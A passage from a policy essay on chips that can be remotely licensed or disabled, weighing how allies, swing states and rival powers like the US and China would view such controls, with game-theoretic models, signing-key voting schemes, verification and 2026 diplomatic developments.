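But allies behave this way because they expect few conflicts, and that expectation can change. In January 2026, President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs to obtain Greenland, a Danish territory, then withdrew the threat within days. A government that expects more such disputes has reason to resist the first demand and to avoid giving Washington new ways to pressure it later.

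Fighter aircraft purchases suggest that an importer might still buy the chips despite the risk of coercion. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025, when European alternatives were available. Two months later, Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more, though it had spent much of the year resisting American claims to Greenland. Denmark already flew the F-35, so a different aircraft would have meant a second set of training, parts and maintenance. Countries with large stocks of NVIDIA chips and software would be in a similar position.

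Europe can also make a cut-off less likely without replacing American chips. Making NVIDIA's chips depends on ASML's machines, and Washington needs Dutch help to keep such equipment from China. In May 2025, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* warned that severe restrictions on allies could lead Japan and the Netherlands to withhold that help. Smaller allies without such an industry would have to rely on others to retaliate for them.

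### States between the blocs

Countries that deal with both Washington and Beijing have the most reason to fear being forced to choose. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, would have used American chips to influence that choice. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), it sorted countries into three groups:

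- Eighteen close allies could buy almost without restriction.
- Most of the world could import about 50,000 advanced AI chips per country through 2027, or twice as many with a government agreement.
- Adversaries such as China and Russia remained effectively shut out.

The middle group included India and more than half of NATO's members. A company based in one of these countries could be exempt from the national cap if it made verifiable commitments on security and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

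NVIDIA and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. They argued that it would push most of the world towards Chinese suppliers, although they also had sales to protect. American officials replied that China could not export many advanced chips while its own needs were unmet. Huawei's decision to shelve its global sales suggests that the officials were right, at least through 2026.

The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so nobody learned whether importers would have obeyed it or looked for other suppliers. Partners including India and Israel did complain about it. On the day of the repeal, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The United States can thus make a substitute less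 attractive without changing its own chips.

The United Arab Emirates has accepted the most visible conditions. G42, an Emirati AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment to get access to NVIDIA chips through a partnership with Microsoft. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

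These deals show that wealthy buyers will make political concessions for American chips. They are weaker evidence that such buyers would buy governed chips, because G42 gave up its Huawei equipment before receiving anything and then got chips that nobody was known to be able to disable.

Malaysia found it hard to keep open the option of using Chinese chips. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips in a national AI project. The government withdrew the announcement the next day, after it drew attention in Washington. In July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or re-export American AI chips, which helped the United States against smugglers. NVIDIA now also imposes conditions on Malaysian and other foreign cloud companies. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that NVIDIA requires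 foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

India has more room to bargain because it is a large market and the United States wants its support against China. In a trade framework in February 2026, the two countries promised to increase trade in GPUs for data centres. India's government also wants Indian companies to design their own GPUs, but it doesn't expect results for several years. Nayara, an Indian company, lost Microsoft services because of a dispute between other governments, but India kept seeking American technology.

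India would have good reason to suspect that Washington would use chip renewals to press unrelated demands. A May 2025 Carnegie Endowment article suggests that Washington could use access to chips to push India to lower its trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and gas, and act against smuggling. The article warns the United States against demanding too much, but it treats new chip sales as a legitimate bargaining tool on all three issues. Renewals would let Washington bargain in the same way over chips that India had already bought.

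### More chips in exchange for controls

Governed chips could also make importers better off. The US government restricts sales to places such as Malaysia partly because it can't be sure where the chips will go. If officials could verify location and use through the chips themselves, they might approve larger shipments with less paperwork. Supporters of the Chip Security Act make this argument, and the diffusion rule applied similar reasoning by offering higher limits to companies that made verifiable commitments.

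This changes the buyer's calculation because the number of chips matters as well as the value of each one. Suppose a country may import either 50,000 ordinary chips or 100,000 governed ones, matching the two caps in the diffusion rule, with the other numbers unchanged. If it can't buy any other chips, the governed shipment is worth more on average as long as the risk of a cut-off is below 33%. If it could add 50,000 alternative chips worth 60 each to the ordinary shipment, that threshold would fall to 13%. A country might therefore accept governed chips to get more chips in total, even if it would never choose a governed chip over an identical ordinary one.

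The offer would be most attractive to countries that already depend on the United States for chips. Malaysia can't prevent Washington from refusing licences for new chips, and it has few other places to buy them. Accepting renewals would give Washington leverage over Malaysia's existing chips as well, but Malaysia might gain enough new ones to make up for that.

However, most of the benefit comes from verifying where the chips are, not from being able to disable them. An American official worried about smuggling needs to know that 10,000 GPUs are still in Kuala Lumpur, and attestation or an inspection could show this without giving anyone the power to disable them. Neither would stop a chip that has already reached China from being used. A rule that disabled chips only outside their approved country would, and honest buyers might accept it, but whoever ran the location servers could also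 disable the chips of a country that had obeyed every rule.

Buyers would also have to trust that the lighter licensing would last. The diffusion rule went from publication to repeal in four months, and the Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and several other countries. A country that accepted governed chips in return for easier access would be left with those chips for years if Washington later restricted access. To make the exchange fairer, it could ask for each chip to be delivered with an operating licence covering most of its working life, so that a change of policy in Washington would affect only new purchases.

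## Whether states would accept common rules on chips

A government that buys governed chips risks losing the use of them. If it also joins an agreement that uses the chips to limit AI development, it accepts restrictions on the AI it can build. It would accept these only if it expected its rivals to keep to the same limits. But anyone with enough control over a rival's chips to enforce the agreement could probably use that control to coerce the rival in other ways.

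### Why a state might refuse

Suppose the United States held the only key for signing chip updates and offered China equal limits on training runs, enforced by the chips. Only the United States could change the limits, and China would have no way to enforce them on American chips. If the United States later tightened the limits for China alone, China could protest that this broke the treaty, but its chips would still accept the signed update and enforce the new limits.

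Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical. The power to disable chips would concentrate geopolitical leverage in one place, which many states would find unacceptable. Designs that spread this power across several countries exist only in outline.

States would also worry about flaws hidden in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their remedies is to put two guarantee processors from rival blocs in each device and lock the device if their outputs differ. A secret weakness in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. They suggest that with two processors, the security hardware might add 10% to the price of a chip instead of 5%. However, a bloc that could make its own processor misbehave would have a new way to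 stop the other bloc's chips.

American sceptics fear instead that the United States would obey an agreement and China would not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to keep others from enforcing them. Chip-enforced rules would partly address this concern, because chips in China would not run forbidden jobs even if the Chinese government wanted them to. This is also the feature China would have most reason to oppose.

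### A model of when cooperation holds

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether an agreement could last. Two rival blocs can either cooperate or race to develop the most powerful AI. Cooperation preserves today's balance of power and is worth 1 to each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. Three numbers then determine whether a bloc would break the agreement:

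- *W* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperating.
- *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe.
- *d* is the chance that the first side to defect wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Defecting is worth *W* × (1 − *c*) × *d* on average, so cooperation holds if this product is below 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10%. Winning might be worth 2 to 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had, but would be worth about 1 if they cared only about keeping what they had. The 10% is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could also lead to war.

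With these values, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *d*, or 1.35*d*, so cooperation holds as long as *d* is below 0.74. A government would need to be almost three times as likely to win as to lose before defecting was worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit on *d* falls to 0.56, so even a modest head start would justify defecting. A 33% chance of catastrophe would bring the limit back to about 0.75. Above some probability of catastrophe, defecting isn't worthwhile even for a side that is sure to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*W*, which would be 67% in their example, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*, or 33%.

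The paper acknowledges that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes cooperation look safer than it is. If defeat were worth 0.3, for instance, the limit on *d* would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The same calculation applies to joining an agreement, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie think that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. With their example values, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state and joining would be worth 1, so it would race. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions worth more than 0.08.

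#### Adding the risk of abuse

Aarne and Petrie's calculation leaves out the risk that someone uses the rules against a state that has joined. The extension below, which is not theirs, adds that risk.

If two evenly matched sides race without an agreement, each has a 50% chance of winning, so racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675, to each. Suppose joining is worth 1 if nobody abuses the rules and nothing if someone does. If the risk of abuse over the whole life of the agreement is *r*, joining is worth 1 − *r* on average, so a state should join only if *r* is below 32.5%. If the agreement lasted ten years and was renewed every three months, a state could accept a risk of just under 1% at each renewal.

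| State's chance of winning a race | Value of racing | Highest acceptable risk if abuse leaves it with 0 | Highest acceptable risk if abuse leaves it with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.405 | 59.5% | Any |
| 50% | 0.675 | 32.5% | 65% |
| 70% | 0.945 | 5.5% | 11% |

A state that expected to win would therefore accept very little risk of abuse and would probably insist on a veto, while one that expected to lose would accept much more risk because its alternative to an agreement is worse. An agreement could then give the most protection to the side that needs it least. The table doesn't apply to countries outside the race, since they could stay out of the agreement without having to compete.

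Control over a rival's chips also makes defecting more tempting. Suppose the first side to defect would win 60% of the time if both sides' chips kept running, so defecting is worth 0.81 and the agreement holds. If the defector could also shut down its rival's chips, its chance of winning might rise to 90%. Defecting would then be worth about 1.22, and the agreement would fail. Whether an agreement is stable depends partly on which states could shut down their rivals' chips.

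### Sharing the signatures

Most of Aarne and Petrie's remedies change how many signatures a chip needs, and from whom. Suppose five states have one vote each, and each independently refuses to sign a given renewal 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block a renewal | Chance that a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |

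Allies would often refuse together, so the lower figures are too optimistic. Still, a lower threshold makes it harder to cut off any state. But it also makes it easier for a few states to pass a rule that the others oppose, so no threshold protects against both dangers.

#### Signatures from every approver

If all the approvers must sign every rule change, none of them can impose a rule on another, but each can demand something in return for its signature. The approver least worried about AI also decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include one that sees little danger in AI.

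Small states would have no key of their own under this arrangement, so they would have little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small states could share a key as a bloc. A shared key would protect the bloc from outsiders, but whichever members controlled the bloc's decisions could use the shared veto for their own purposes.

#### Voting

In *k*-of-*n* voting, a change needs *k* votes out of *n*. If a change needs four votes out of five, blocking it takes two votes, because the other four voters can outvote a single objector. In general, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which would be one vote in this example.

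A treaty can also give a state a vote that never changes the result. Suppose the United States and China have two votes each, India has one, and a proposal again needs four to pass. A proposal then passes only if both the United States and China support it, however India votes.

Aarne and Petrie think states might accept majority decisions if they did not know which states would be outvoted. China and the United States could guess which, so majority voting would hardly reassure them.

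The voting rules could also change, since an update can replace the signers. Petrie and Aarne note that different kinds of updates could require different numbers of signatures. If four votes out of five were enough to replace signers, four states could remove the fifth state's key and then write rules without that state. The treaty could require a unanimous vote to remove a key, but then a state caught cheating could block the removal of its own key.

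#### Renewal by a majority

If a majority can extend the current ruleset, no single approver can block the extension, but approvers who prefer the current rules gain power. For example, three of five states could keep renewing a loose limit on training runs for years while the other two argued for a tighter one.

Letting a single approver renew the rules would allow a more serious abuse. An approver could publicly sign a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Attestation would expose chips still on the old version, unless the state claimed that they had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that no approver could issue two conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

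#### Licences from any one of several states

Coercion is hardest when a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. Petrie mentions the opposite arrangement for his off-switch, in which several independent parties must all approve before a chip can be used, so any one of them could stop every chip.

A state with only one friend among the signers would depend on that friend. If Russia could get licences only from China, China could demand more from Russia at every renewal, even though Russia had nothing to fear from the group as a whole. Any one signer could also keep a rule-breaker's chips running, so the arrangement would do little to help enforce an agreement among rivals.

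#### A baseline that nobody can withdraw

If a baseline ruleset left an evenly matched state with 0.5 instead of 0 after abuse, the highest risk of abuse that state should accept would rise from 32.5% to 65%. Aarne and Petrie think a broad baseline could replace the separate renewal vote and make majority decisions more acceptable, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could fall back on the baseline.

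They doubt, though, that major states would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely, and the baseline would not cover such research. A baseline would also move much of the bargaining to the start of the agreement. A powerful state could insist on a narrow baseline before it signed, and no state could widen it later without the help of all the others.

#### Rules that can only loosen

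Rules could be designed never to become stricter. The simplest way is to have no expiry date and let chip owners decide whether to update, since owners would install only versions that gave them more freedom. Nobody could then use an update to take computing power away.

The first ruleset would have to be strict, because nobody could tighten it later. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a major AI incident persuades governments to ban all computing jobs above a moderate size on the new chips. Governments then permit one type of job at a time. An approver could still coerce others by refusing to sign a permission they wanted.

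Optional updates might also become compulsory in practice. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would not share advanced models with any chip that can't prove it runs a recent version. A country that declined an update would keep its chips but lose access to the newest models. And if updates were optional, nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw in the original version.

A ruleset could in principle restrict later rulesets in other ways, such as by banning rules that disadvantage particular states. Aarne and Petrie think such a ban would be very hard to define precisely enough for a chip to apply.

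#### The internet's shared key

A shared signing key with regular deadlines already protects the root of the domain name system, which directs computers to the directories for endings such as .com and .ru. ICANN, a non-profit in California, has managed the key since 2010. It lets computers check that the root's answers are genuine. To use the key, at least three of seven volunteer officers from various countries must meet at one of two secure sites. They usually approve about three months of signatures at a time. If the signatures ran out, computers that check them would reject the root's answers, and many people would lose access to most websites.

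The system has coped with disruptions to its schedule. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days. That April, with the pandemic restricting travel, the officers approved nine months of signatures at once. Common rules on chips would need a similar reserve of advance signatures, but a longer reserve would also give a state more time to ignore a new rule.

ICANN has also refused to use its position against a country. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN replied that its role was to keep the internet working. This is encouraging but limited evidence that shared control over chips could work. The officers don't represent rival governments, and nobody expects the key to limit what a country can do. Both secure sites are in the United States, so ICANN's independence depends partly on American restraint.

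### Agreements that only verify

States could also agree on limits and check compliance without giving anyone the power to disable chips. If one side broke the limits, the others would probably respond by abandoning them too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible may depend on whether states can check one another's compliance.

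Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable than a shared ruleset. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once, because its chips would be unrestricted. The first defector's chance of winning would stay near 50%, which makes defecting worth only about 0.68 in their example. Under a shared ruleset, a state that secretly freed its chips could build up a lead while its rival was still trying to remove the restrictions on its own.

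But an agreement that provided only for verification could collapse very quickly, because both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for forbidden work. A ruleset might be more stable if breaking the rules for a few hours could give one side a decisive advantage, although in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such an advantage plausible.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, shows the appeal and the weakness of verification without a power to disable. As Ansari notes, the agency works with the consent of member states and can't shut down their facilities remotely. Nearly every country has accepted its inspections. But North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Other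 governments had almost four years to respond after the expulsion but failed to prevent the test.

#### A shrinking time to respond

The longer an agreement to pause AI development lasts, the less time governments might have to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months if the cheating began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two.

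The two countries don't need to catch every violation. In Gan's example, cooperating is worth 2.5, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and racing after the other side finds out is worth 1. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works.

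Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the example, a country that cheated and overtook its rival would still lose the longer race once the rival resumed work. Even without these assumptions, checks that are good enough at the start of a pause may not be good enough later. A shared ruleset would depend less on catching violations in time, since governed chips would not run the forbidden work.

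#### Finding hidden chips

Verification also works only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. But Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and it had also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As AI methods improve and dangerous work needs fewer chips, hidden sites will become harder to find.

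Inspectors can start work before chips have new security features. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that they could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. If these checks left too much doubt, a state could switch off its own chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, while keeping control of the switch itself. *The Closing Window* describes such a shutdown as a last resort.

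However, inspections would give other states a great deal of information. An agreement limited to verification removes the chokepoint effect but keeps the panopticon effect, and other states could use a list of a country's data centres to choose targets.

Inspectors can't punish anyone, so some proposals add pressure through trade. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes allowing only countries with internationally certified AI regulation to import advanced chips. A country that lost its certificate would face something like an export ban, but the chips it already had would keep working.

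Most detailed proposals would go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's survey of possible methods. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include kill switches and three include licences that chips need to keep running; one set includes both, and two include neither. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed whether the methods were technically feasible but not whether governments would accept the loss of sovereignty.

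### The case for a mutual veto

Some writers see the power to disable a rival's chips as a reason for both sides to be careful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which each major power holds back from seeking AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Aarne and Petrie compare a mutual veto over chips to a less destructive version of this standoff. A state that already expected cyberattacks or missile strikes on its data centres might prefer that its rival had the option of refusing to sign updates for its chips instead.

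The veto could cover only part of a country's computing supply. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips for AI research from chips that run finished models, so that a refusal would stop only new development. The veto could also apply only to training runs that go beyond any done before. They see a case for this on grounds of fairness too, since AI that could endanger everyone should perhaps need the consent of all the major powers.

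In the model, a veto stabilises an agreement if it makes cheating less likely to succeed. For example, the agreement fails if the first defector would win 90% of the time. But if the victim can disable the defector's chips, and doing so restores an even race in 60% of cases, the defector's chance of winning falls to 66%, defecting is worth about 0.89, and the agreement holds. The victim could retaliate even after losing its own chips, because it would still have its signing key.

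The veto would work only if neither side could secretly free its own chips from it. Even a suspicion that a rival had done so might push a government to act first. In nuclear deterrence, each side can be fairly sure that some of the other's weapons would survive an attack, but a government would find it much harder to be sure that a rival had not found a flaw in a chip.

The leading country would also give up more under a mutual veto. The United States might see it as a way for China to extract American technology, and would probably agree only if it thought China could otherwise stop it by more dangerous means.

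### Proposals and talks in 2026

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, is one of the most detailed recent proposals for cooperation between the United States and China. As Gan summarises it, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres. The pause would last five years, but cooperation in Gan's example breaks down in less than two. Gan finds that matching commitments to safety research would prolong cooperation, but only by about seven months.

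The plan tries to avoid relying on trust. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending it, argues that if both countries know where all the chips are, neither can defect even if it wants to. That is too strong, because a country that knows where its rival's chips are must still respond if the rival starts using them. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's writers, treats the collapse of the deal as a bigger danger than secret projects. It suggests preparing for "mutually assured compute destruction", so that the two sides could still limit computing power if the deal broke down.

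Data centres might be easier to control than individual chips, because it is much easier to blow up a data centre than to detect someone on the other side of the world tampering with a chip. *5 plan a scenarios* points out that chip-level rules would be less intrusive and would let private companies keep building. However, such rules would leave open what to do about the chips that already exist.

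An earlier draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is more explicit about who would be in charge. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each able to verify compliance independently, though other powerful states might join later. Countries that refused to join the agreement could face sanctions, so many would have to follow rules they had little part in writing.

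The two governments have agreed on much less, and the steps described below don't limit anyone's chips. In September 2026 they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

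On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, publicly rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. His objection concerns whether China would comply, so better verification might weaken it.

China may want chips in return for any agreement. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject any deal that eases those controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. China would be unlikely to rely on governed chips without a key of its own, though they might look like a compromise because the United States could sell more of them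 without giving up all control.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Earlier, in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The two countries could start preparing verification measures before agreeing on whether either should be able to switch off the other's chips.
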